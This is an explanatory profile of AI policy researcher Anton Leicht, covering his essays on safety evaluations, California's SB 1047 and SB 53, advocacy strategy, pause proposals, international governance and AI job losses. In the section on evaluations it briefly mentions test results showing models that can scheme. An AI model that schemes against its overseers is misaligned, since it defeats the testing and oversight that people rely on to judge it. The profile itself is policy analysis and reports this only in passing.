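# Anton Leicht on the politics of AI safety and middle-power strategy

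## Who is Anton Leicht, and how does he analyse AI policy?

Anton Leicht is a German policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He writes about the politics of artificial intelligence, mostly in a Substack newsletter called *Threading the Needle*. He focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. Much of his work concerns the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, funders and advocacy groups who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He takes their worries seriously but often disagrees with their tactics.

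Leicht came to AI policy from philosophy. The University of Bayreuth's page *Anton Leicht* lists a bachelor's degree from Münster and a master's in Philosophy and Public Policy from the London School of Economics. His doctoral project at Bayreuth began as a study of normative uncertainty (how to act when you don't know which moral view is right) and its implications for the design of artificial agents. The project became more political, and the dissertation he has submitted is about democratic oversight of AI agents, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Anton Leicht*.

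Alongside the philosophy, he worked in German politics as a policy adviser in the Bundestag and as an analyst and lobbyist at the consultancy Berlin Global Advisors. When the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2025) interviewed him that April for *The political economy of AI*, Leicht was a policy specialist at KIRA, an independent AI policy think tank. He later joined Carnegie, first as a visiting scholar and by 2026 as a fellow.

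### *Threading the Needle*

The oldest post in the archive of Leicht's newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, dates from 13 December 2024, and regular essays start on 30 January 2025. Other pieces from 2024 first appeared on his personal website. An older Carnegie Endowment profile describes the newsletter as weekly, but in the first half of 2026 he published roughly two essays a month. He sorts his essays under three headings, "Politics & AI Policy", "Geopolitics & Middle Powers" and "Political Strategy". He uses "middle power" to mean a country with real economic or political weight but no frontier AI developer of its own.

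He seems to write for people who already work on AI policy. His essays assume some knowledge of the groups involved and tend to end with advice to one of them, whether safety advocates, a government or, in one case, a company. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he said he was surprised by how readily Americans took up his ideas, and that a similar newsletter in many European countries would not get half as far in five years.

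The evidence of Leicht's reach is mostly professional. He lists recent pieces in *Foreign Affairs*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Grand Continent*. In June 2026 he published an essay on AI and jobs with Dean W. Ball, a well-known critic of the California safety bill discussed below. In an interview with Leicht for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to the safety movement, Tom Reed said his pieces "somehow sound both secret and obvious". None of this shows that anyone in office has acted on his work.

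### Granting the forecast

Leicht usually leaves technical disputes to others. He takes a claim about AI as given and asks what it would lead companies, officials and voters to do. *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, his December 2024 essay, discusses evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do or tends to do. In it, he explicitly declines to judge whether the tests are any good and looks at who benefits from their results.

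Alarming findings get attention for the testers and also make the developer look good, since a model that can scheme is evidently capable. One reader may see a dangerous ability in a result where another sees a machine doing what someone prompted it to do. The company releases the model anyway, and each release after a frightening test makes the next test easier to ignore. Leicht therefore wanted evaluations to end in a plain recommendation on whether to release the model.

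Leicht takes the same approach to a much bigger forecast in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that AI would soon match human abilities (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that superintelligence would follow within about a year. He also predicted that the US government would take over the work along the way, in what he called "The Project". Leicht accepted the technical claims "for the sake of argument" and focused on the incentives.

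Leicht first questioned whether investors would fund the work. They have to pay for several generations of models between 2024 and AGI. If they believe Aschenbrenner, they also expect spies to target the company that gets close and the government to take it over, which leaves them little reason to invest. Leicht then questioned the timing. On Aschenbrenner's account, early AGI is fairly safe and manageable, so it gives governments little reason to panic, while superintelligence arrives too soon afterwards for a slow government to organise a response. Governments would have to become alarmed in the narrow gap between the two. Finally, companies that expect nationalisation may stay just below the level that would alarm officials, or hide their progress and skip a generation, which would undercut safety measures that rely on gradual improvement.

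Leicht's argument about money has held up worst. By 2026 he was himself describing the leading developers to 80,000 Hours as trillion-dollar companies that depend on selling exclusive frontier models. He also strayed from his own method here, because doubting that the next models would sell partly means doubting how good they would be.

The timing argument looks better so far. Washington intervened in 2026 over Fable, a model from the developer Anthropic, but the intervention fell far short of The Project. Leicht told ChinaTalk that officials accepted the model's release once they trusted the filters that stop it from helping with dangerous requests.

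### AI labs as companies

In July 2024 Leicht and Dominik Hermle published *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many safety advocates write. It criticised the habit of treating OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as something between a business and a public-spirited research institute.

The argument rests on the cost of compute, the computing power needed to train a model. A developer has to stay at the frontier to matter, and only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can fund that. Those backers will not spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons when a less scrupulous rival would sell it. So even a developer whose founders care mostly about safety must behave like a profit maximiser or lose its funding to one. The main example was OpenAI's board,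 which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back under pressure from Microsoft.

Leicht and Hermle concluded that unusual corporate structures will give way once they cost significant money. They argued that "responsible scaling policies", the documents in which developers set out their own safety rules, last only as long as management wants them to, and that turning them into law would mean starting from a draft the industry wrote. They regarded the developers' policy teams as lobbyists, however sincere the people in them, and argued that safety-minded graduates should stop treating those jobs as a way to advance AI safety. They exempted technical safety research, because companies also want reliable products.

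The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised billions from profit-seeking investors while letting self-appointed insiders override those investors and decide how much profit to give up for humanity's benefit. This complicates Leicht and Hermle's argument, though they could reply that OpenAI's board also had formal powers in 2023 and those powers didn't help. Still, the mechanism they describe depends on investors refusing to back a company that might sacrifice profit, and investors have backed two such companies. Investors may assume that nobody will ever use the override, or the pressure may be weaker than Leicht and Hermle supposed. We would need a case with serious revenue at stake to tell.

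Leicht returned to the subject on 5 December 2025 in *Anthropic Against Itself*, and his view had shifted. He described Anthropic as a company that acts on its stated values even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but he complained that it had taken on too many roles. It wanted to be a neutral authority on what AI is doing in the world, an advocate for particular laws, and a political outsider that kept its distance from the Trump administration.

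When a frontier developer both reports evidence of AI risks and campaigns for regulation, the two roles undermine each other. If a model came close to causing a disaster, someone would have to establish that AI was involved and say so publicly. A frontier developer is unusually well placed to do that, since it sees how people use its models and normally has no reason to raise false alarms. But if the same developer is campaigning for regulation, opponents will treat its alarming findings as campaign material, and it may then release still more alarming findings to compensate. Leicht advised Anthropic to do less politics and protect its credibility, arguing that other people can lobby but almost nobody else has the data.

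This is a change from 2024, when he and Hermle wanted people to read a developer's policy work only as lobbying. He still thinks audiences discount whatever an interested party tells them. He repeated that point to ChinaTalk in 2026, adding that Anthropic's predictions are not wrong merely because the company also advocates policies that follow from them.

### The veto of SB 1047

Leicht's essay on California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good test of his method because he predicted consequences in it, and enough time has passed to check them. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*. A rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation is called a compute threshold.

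According to Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, developers above the threshold would have had to publish and follow written safety protocols, take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophic harms such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, build in a way to shut their models down, and submit to yearly outside audits. Supporters thought these requirements mostly put existing voluntary promises into law. Opponents thought the dangers were speculative and that the requirements would hurt competitiveness and the developers who build on openly published models.

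The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) questioned whether cost and computation were the right test, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, expected the damage to spread well beyond California, in four ways.

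Leicht thought the veto would make laissez-faire policy easier to defend everywhere. Its defenders could argue that if rich California couldn't afford a safety law, a struggling European economy couldn't either, and that if a left-leaning government at the centre of the industry was unconvinced, anyone further away had little reason to be convinced. In his view, advocates had made this worse by insisting that the bill was minimal, because now even a minimal bill had failed.

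He also expected doubts about enforcement. Most leading developers are based in California, so stopping an illegal training run would often require the state's help. Foreign lawmakers might wonder whether their rules would work without it. He thought it would have been better if the bill had never existed, because then nobody would have known California's position.

Leicht thinks compute thresholds lost credibility. Their defenders admit that computation is a rough proxy for danger but reply that nothing better exists. That argument works among people who want a law, but opponents who would be happy with no law don't need an alternative, and they could now quote Newsom.

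Finally, the fight over SB 1047 polarised AI safety policy. Conservatives had been able to support it at little political risk because it was seen as common sense. The fight produced an organised opposition of industry, open-source advocates and sceptical academics, who were ready to fight the next bill early. Leicht conceded that this would have happened even if Newsom had signed the bill, but the veto meant that the movement faced this opposition without having gained the law.

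### What came after

Others read the veto differently at the time. The day after it, Ball noted in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session and had promised more regulation. Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency rules. Bailey (2024) likewise thought the veto might lead to more pragmatic laws, in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*.

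They were closer to right about California than Leicht was. On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists its main parts: developers must disclose how they manage risk, whistleblowers get protection, and the state sets up a public computing cluster. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. The law also looks a lot like the route Leicht and Hermle had warned against, since it turns the developers' practice of publishing their own safety rules into a legal duty.

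SB 53 keeps the earlier compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* groups it with New York's RAISE Act as laws aimed only at large frontier developers. Leicht had predicted that the next bills would keep the thresholds and that opponents would use the thresholds to attack them. Whatever use opponents made of Newsom's words, he signed SB 53, and it probably helped that exceeding the threshold now brought mainly paperwork.

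The worry about enforcement remains mostly untested. California has shown that it will regulate its own developers by requiring disclosure, but foreign governments can infer little from that about whether the state would help them halt a training run.

The prediction about laissez-faire policy is harder to judge. Brookings notes that the federal debate did stall, partly over competitiveness. In December 2025 Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reported that New York's governor was cutting the RAISE Act back towards SB 53. That same week, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (a form of federal preemption, in which the federal government overrides or blocks the states). This fits what Leicht expected, but Trump won the presidential election five weeks after the veto, and that seems a much bigger cause than anything Newsom wrote.

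Leicht's best prediction was that AI politics would polarise. By late 2025 he could describe a "tech-right coalition" that had emerged in opposition to SB 1047, and two rival super PACs (funds that can spend without limit on elections), Leading the Future for the accelerationists and Public First for the safety side. But organised opposition did not make every bill unwinnable. SB 53 passed the California Senate by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Leicht suspected it would have passed even without Anthropic's support.

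In the veto essay, Leicht declined to blame the movement's strategy, writing that a campaign can fail without having been a mistake. Less than five months later, he named that strategy the 2023 playbook and called it obsolete.

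## Why does he think AI safety advocates have the wrong strategy?

The 2023 strategy relied on first impressions. Respected experts met leaders who knew little about AI, explained the technology and warned of its dangers. Leicht's main example in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. His government then founded an AI safety institute, which other countries copied, and hosted a summit that led to international commitments and a scientific report.

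Leicht thinks this worked because clear explanations of AI were scarce and politicians knew they needed them. He had already argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the political opening ChatGPT created was too small for everything advocates tried to do with it. By February 2025, many politicians believed they understood AI, so they were harder to brief. The experts also no longer looked neutral, because their positions on SB 1047 were public and Republicans linked AI safety with Biden-era regulation however advocates phrased it.

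Gabriel Alfour, who designed a campaign against extinction risk for the group ControlAI, thinks advocates never made a first impression on most policymakers. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most policymakers have not heard of extinction risk from AI, and that policy groups wrongly act as if persuasion were the hard part. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly says that policymakers start with almost no awareness and move through stages, and argues that advocates neglect basic ways of moving them along.

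Leicht concedes that many politicians still don't grasp what is coming. He disagrees with safety advocates about whether politicians who did grasp it would act. He expects that most wouldn't, because nothing rewards them for acting.

### Three missing levers

Voters could supply the reward. Polls find that most people support safety regulation, but in early 2025 AI safety lacked salience, meaning that people did not rank it among the issues they cared about most. Opponents could tie their case to growth, red tape and American supremacy, which voters did care about. Leicht partly blames the safety movement's origins in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had chosen to persuade elites and never learned to address the public.

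AI has since become a more salient issue for voters. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll on November's midterm elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares named other factors, including corruption and the cost of living. The question also combines AI with data centres, so we can't tell how many of these voters were thinking about catastrophe.

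A political party could also adopt the cause and legislate when it next won. Leicht saw little sign of this in 2025. Democrats barely reacted when Vice President JD Vance disavowed AI safety at the Paris summit that February. Republicans kept treating safety as a Democratic project, so the movement faced partisan opposition without gaining a party's support. The 2026 midterms went well for Democrats and for supporters of AI regulation, but the results don't commit the party to laws against catastrophic risk.

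Failing that, a bill can pass quietly with votes from both parties, through what people in Washington call "Secret Congress". This only works for policies with small downsides, since large ones tempt somebody to start a partisan fight. Leicht thought the downsides of safety policy were too large, and mostly political. It clashed with deregulation and looked like a concession to China.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone suggests getting around the political difficulty by looking for policies that reduce AI risk and also serve something the government already wants, such as AI-assisted vaccine development or preparation for cyberattacks on infrastructure. Leicht could accept most of this, but it leaves out binding limits on developers, which are the source of the political difficulty.

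Whittlestone also wants regulation drafted and ready for when an AI incident revives interest. Leicht had warned against relying on such an incident. Three Mile Island turned Americans against nuclear power while doing tolerable harm, but he thought AI could go well until it goes catastrophically wrong. He does believe in preparing for political openings, though, and in January 2026 he told readers of *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* to get ready for the months between the midterms and the presidential primaries.

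### Renaming and quick wins

Leicht thought officials would see through advocates at once if they kept their agenda and renamed it "AI security", as their lack of leverage might tempt them to do. If the same people ask for the same limits on open models under a new name, somebody will ask what has changed, and they will need a better answer than "security sounds great to Republicans". A new name helps only if advocates have given something up, perhaps their objections to treating AI as a national security race.

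In a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reader welcomed the essay as a call for reframing, though Leicht wrote nearly the opposite. A commenter replied that preventing AI from killing everyone may be a poor slogan but is still what he cares about, which leaves people like him little to trade away.

Leicht also warned against seeking quick wins through strict enforcement of whatever safety rules survived in Europe, state bills (including another fight in California), and alliances with groups such as environmentalists who oppose data centres. He argued that whenever one of these measures hurt a start-up or looked absurd, opponents could blame the safety movement, and a later change in the movement's agenda would be less believable. He doubted that state laws would affect frontier developers enough to justify this risk.

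Leicht's advice on California has held up poorly. The same legislature passed SB 53 seven months later without the disaster he feared. By March 2026 he was himself recommending overlapping state, federal and international rules on transparency and whistleblowers, and thought that work was going well.

### Unbundling

A week after the February essay, Leicht published a sequel, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*. He proposed a more varied set of separate safety organisations with different ideas. These could take more chances and would be harder to attack all at once.

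Leicht developed this argument most fully in *The Flood*, an essay from the summer of 2026. Employees of frontier AI developers were about to grow rich from stock market listings, and many would probably spend some of the money on politics. He feared that it would all go to a few organisations with the same strategy.

His example was the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It offered a federal version of the strongest state rules on frontier AI in exchange for preempting many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. One reason was the three-year preemption clause, which, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, could override some child-safety bills without an adequate replacement and would stop states from tightening their frontier rules.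 The groups also expected better terms later.

Leicht liked the draft but thought people could reasonably reject it. He objected that nearly the whole movement had made the same bet, so a politician who cared about safety and wanted a different deal had nobody to turn to.

A small cluster of groups is also an easy target. In a New York congressional primary, safety donors backed Alex Bores, and the accelerationist super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Bores lost despite $19 million in support. Leicht concluded that money helps a politician find a workable message on AI, but that further spending soon stops helping because it attracts opposing money.

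Defenders of the present approach reply that Democrats will drive any regulation, and that they need unions and child-safety groups to win. Leicht takes this seriously but isn't sure enough of any one agenda to rely on it alone. His caution seems right while nobody knows which safety policy is best. His plan would also produce public fights between safety groups, which he mostly welcomes. But members of Congress who hear these groups contradict one another would have an easy excuse to wait.

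### Against a mass movement

Other advocates responded to the lack of voters by trying to recruit some. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience, and the protest group PauseAI was growing. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that these efforts would probably do more harm than good.

People join a movement for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they tend to see a change of demands as betrayal. But safety policy has to change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, would have ended up campaigning for something unworkable. Supporters also can't see whether they are winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can move from seatbelts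 to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths.

Leicht's example of a movement tied to a single demand was the Brexit campaign. One reader commented on the essay that much the same coalition had since regrouped around new demands, and that populist movements often thrive on shifting goals. The reader added that this rarely produces good policy, so the objection weakens Leicht's mechanism more than his conclusion.

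The writer Robin Sloan describes a better counterexample, a march past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. The marchers wanted the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly did the same. That demand doesn't depend on a particular model or threshold, and anyone can check whether the executives have made the promise.

Leicht also worries about movement capture, in which other causes displace the one a movement was founded for. To grow, an AI safety movement would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes keep supporters engaged better than arguments about losing control of AI, so the movement's goals would gradually shift toward them.

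In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Celia Ford argues that these same everyday grievances may be what gets people to discuss extinction risk. An organiser she quotes insists that people who worry about their livelihoods can also "believe in Skynet". The reader responses Transformer published were divided. One reader complained that safety organisations make outsiders feel crazy if they don't expect doom, while another feared that tying safety to other causes would change what the movement was fighting for.

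A rebuttal on LessWrong, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, contends that an anti-AI movement is coming regardless, so safety advocates should join and steer it. Leicht replied in the comments that he also expects the movement. He doubts that safety advocates could steer it precisely enough, and thinks they would damage their own position by trying. Joining makes sense if almost any slowdown helps, but Leicht has the better case if only a policy as precise as a verified international agreement would help.

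He also feared that support would look manufactured. Politicians care about a few thousand activists because they see them as a sign of a wider public mood, and they will stop seeing them that way if safety donors turn out to have organised them. When a reader accused him of wanting to keep the public out, Leicht answered that he objects only to building public engagement as a strategy, not to people organising themselves.

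Safety advocates did face accusations of manufactured support. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes a wave of online attacks accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. He reports that several politicians and the White House took up the claim, and that industry insiders were amplifying it. But the targets included former employees and established organisations, so advocates might have been attacked even without a mass movement. The attacks also didn't stop candidates who favoured regulation from doing well in November.

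Finally, Leicht expected a movement to hurt moderate experts. Research on protest suggests that radicals can make moderates look reasonable if the public can tell them apart. Telling them apart would be difficult in AI safety, because the same donors may fund both and few outsiders know the field. Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall had already hurt AI safety by association.

Instead, he recommended narrow groups that speak for one constituency on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress through legislation on child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise around copyright and workers around their jobs. These groups have a more consistent message, and safety researchers don't get blamed for the groups' mistakes.

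### Against a pause

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause.

He thinks the world has been lucky so far because AI progress depends on huge, visible computing facilities, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could ruin the investors behind this arrangement, and whoever restarted the work might do it in secret or under an authoritarian government.

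*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that Leicht treats a pause like drawing a new hand of cards, when it is meant to buy time. Leicht admitted that he hadn't developed this part well, but added that today's AI developers would probably not survive a pause, while everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible. This reply makes his fear more plausible, but it depends on a guess about how investors would behave.

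Leicht's political argument is that a pause appeals to the populist left and the populist right, and few ideas with that backing reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, found the same pairing still in place in September. Leicht also saw no moderates offering a milder version, since the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours.

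If the coalition did win, he expects it to pass an American pause without a treaty, which would push computing power, money and talent abroad. A treaty takes years, and the politicians involved want an achievement before the primaries, so they would pass the domestic part first and promise to negotiate later.

Critics replied that the bill already included export controls on chips, and that America's security establishment would resist a pause that bound only America. Leicht thought supply chains would eventually move around the controls. He thought the second objection held only if security officials could delay a popular law for months or years but couldn't or wouldn't kill it.

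In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal AI department. The bill has not become law, as Leicht would have predicted. But he had expected politicians to drop catastrophic risk in favour of jobs, and this bill is about superintelligence, which is closer to the movement's own concerns. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht had questioned whether getting Sanders to talk about AI safety was a win, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes his warning that "salience-fishing" makes politics more volatile.

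Leicht's own plan starts with transparency rules, then adds independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if the audits find that only a global pause would make AI safe enough. In March, his only answer was that nobody yet knew enough.

Leicht moved closer to supporting a pause in November. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) still calls a pause a blunder but wants governments to be able to slow AI down. They could limit the computing power used for research, make developers meet safety standards before continuing, or cap how much progress is allowed at a time. He would use all three in sequence. Without such measures, he expects frightened politicians to do something cruder, such as shutting down a lab. He also thinks Washington could now act without a deal with China because America's lead is large.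 This is in tension with his March warning about acting alone, although slowing an industry is less likely to disperse it than stopping it.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues for pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiating. This is the order of events that Leicht fears. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, Leicht's domestic measures won't be enough, however well governments design them.

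### Treaties and summits

Leicht's doubts about international agreement predate the pause debate. In March 2025 he published *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, on why countries might never agree on preventive rules. In February 2026 he argued in *What AI Summits Are For* that the best international AI policy is to fix national strategies. In *The Delhi Gap*, published nine days later, he described a mismatch between the trillions of dollars staked on AI and the outlook of billions of people, and wrote that one side must be catastrophically wrong.

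In the pause essay, he argues that a treaty is difficult because a single country that stays out can become the new home for AI development. That country would gain the investment, and its government could show voters that it stood up to an unpopular America. He also argues that Washington has too little goodwill among its allies and too little leverage over China to force an agreement through quickly.

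In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses what that would take. Leicht wants the industry to agree first on what counts as slower, whether by capabilities, computing power or the division of staff and money. Someone, perhaps independent evaluators working inside the companies, would then have to check compliance. The government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, bind companies that refuse to join, and eventually extend the arrangement to other countries. Leicht noted that President Trump had shown no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

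Scott Singer, his Carnegie colleague, covered China and attributed Beijing's dismissal of the companies' appeal as "fearmongering" to its rivalry with Washington. He thought Beijing might change its position if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find that Chinese technology and policy specialists are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it, much like specialists in the United States. That leaves more room for a deal than the official statements suggest, though a treaty is still a long way off.

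Events that autumn mostly went as Leicht would expect. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

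UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants stronger governance of AI. In September he told the General Assembly that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us" (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). On 23 November he called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). If the US and China both accept binding oversight by then, Leicht will have been too pessimistic.

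## How does he expect job losses and public anger to change American AI politics?

Leicht doubts that fear of catastrophe will move many voters, but he expects job losses to. He made this case in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in February 2025, about a week after OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports. He argued that people notice when they or their friends lose work, and vote accordingly, and that every major party already knows how to campaign on jobs. He thought the first question at any press conference on AI might soon be about employment, crowding out safety and China.

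That would leave safety advocates with an awkward choice among three options, and Leicht didn't pick one. They could side with workers who want AI slowed down, but then the pro-technology officials in power would stop listening to them. If they sided with the industry, a public backlash would hit them too. They could also avoid taking sides and pitch technical ideas to both parties, though Leicht doubted that costly measures such as a slowdown could pass without popular support.

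He also saw trouble on the right. Trump's coalition combined populists who had promised voters jobs with a "tech right" of executives and investors who thought slowing AI was unconscionable. The two sides had already fought in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that programmers were hardly resisting the automation of their work, and that such politics would matter little compared with superintelligence. Leicht replied that coding tools weren't yet good enough to displace many people, and that politics would determine which policies were possible on the way to superintelligence.

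### Demand before a programme

By June 2025, Barack Obama and Steve Bannon were both predicting that AI job losses would become a major political issue. In *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, Leicht warned that politicians would want to act before anyone had offered them a sensible policy. For each existing idea, he asked whether a mainstream politician would happily introduce it as a bill tomorrow.

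He thought none of them passed. A universal basic income would keep people solvent but give them no leverage, since a government that no longer needs workers could stop paying them, and most Americans opposed the idea in 2020. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, but few voters would know what to do with it. Bans on AI in particular jobs would last only until less restricted competitors won. Leicht liked the idea of steering developers towards tools that assist workers, but the industry was already building autonomous agents because they were more profitable.

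He expected politicians to fill the gap with recycled ideas, such as tariffs or the automation limits that dockworkers had sought. The gap remained a year later, when Ramamurti expressed surprise in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that policymakers had offered so few ideas for workers despite all their proposals on data centres.

### Normal automation, then displacement

In his next essay, *AI & Jobs: Two Phases Of Automation*, Leicht thinks two competing predictions about AI are probably both right. He expects AI to destroy some jobs and create others at first, as earlier machines did, and to make most human labour obsolete later.

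During normal automation, AI agents beat people at narrow tasks and people move to the tasks that remain. Some workers lose out, but total employment holds up. Cheaper services attract more customers, which can create new work around those services (Jevons paradox), and pay rises in jobs that machines can't speed up (Baumol's cost disease). Displacement begins once agents can do whole jobs without human help in so many fields that workers have no other jobs to move to. In July 2025, Leicht expected normal automation within a year or two and guessed that displacement would follow perhaps five years later.

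If so, people who warn of mass displacement will look wrong for years and may lose politicians' trust just before they turn out to be right. Even mild disruption could also make the public too angry for careful reform. Leicht wants those who give these warnings to say from the start that the early effects will look normal, and to support ordinary measures such as wage insurance anyway. He also wants governments to make developers disclose how customers use their models to automate work.

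In *AI & Jobs: Leverage without Labor*, he considers a future in which AI does nearly all the work. He expects welfare systems to survive for a while out of habit. But people support them partly because they can imagine needing them, and a small class of owners would gradually stop imagining that. Everyone else could no longer strike for a better deal. He concludes that automation shouldn't outpace the institutions that have to handle it.

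### Which party turns against AI?

In August 2025 Leicht argued in *AI & Jobs: Enter Populism?* that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs. He described four "attractors", by which he meant forces that pull the parties towards a position:

- Democratic populists already campaign against large corporations, so an anti-AI message suits them, and they can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to big tech.
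- Republicans are in power while AI spreads. Voters won't believe a party that campaigns against something it has presided over and celebrated, and turning on AI would also cost it the tech right's money.
- The most exposed workers are young, urban and white-collar, and these groups lean Democratic. Republicans can treat the losses as other people's problem.
- Republicans have a hopeful story to tell, in which AI eliminates some office jobs but creates blue-collar work building data centres.

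Republican leaders have mostly behaved as he predicted. By December 2025, his Carnegie colleague Jon Bateman thought the party was becoming the "pro-AI" party (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025). But some prominent Republicans, such as Bannon and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have not taken that position.

The hopeful story has held up less well, because protests against data centres have spread across the country. Leicht told ChinaTalk in the summer of 2026 that companies could probably win over individual towns with local investment. He was less sure they could win over state politicians, who can point to a huge building as a symbol of outside money and unwelcome change.

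### Jobs and polls so far

Public opinion has changed faster than the job market. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, noted in the same interview that American unemployment was still low, and Leicht said companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. Newport reports in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?* that some AI executives have begun to back away from talk of mass automation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

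This is the credibility problem Leicht warned about, but it doesn't show that he is right about displacement. Someone who thinks AI will only ever be normal automation would expect the same low unemployment. Forecasts don't settle the question either, since *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

Leicht has argued that anxiety about losing jobs matters more in politics than the losses themselves, and the polls mostly support him. Brookings says American opinion of AI turned starkly negative within a year. Ramamurti cites June 2026 polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was still a lower-tier concern but rising faster than any other issue. At that rate it could be a top economic concern by the 2028 primaries. However, *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds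 that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, and that answers depend on how pollsters frame the question.

Leicht told ChinaTalk that a rise in unemployment of one percentage point might be enough to turn this anxiety into a crisis, especially if it hit young graduates. Many voters have children who hope for an office career, and fewer could identify with a displaced steelworker near retirement.

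### Betting on young workers

A year after complaining that nobody had a programme, Leicht co-wrote one, *Betting on Humans* (Leicht and Ball, 2026). *Betting on Humans* starts from the premise that nobody knows what AI will do to work. Leicht and Ball oppose measures that freeze today's jobs in place, such as automation bans and mandatory reviews before layoffs. On ChinaTalk, Leicht used Germany as a cautionary example, where strong job protection suited an economy that steadily improved its cars but made it hard to move workers into anything new.

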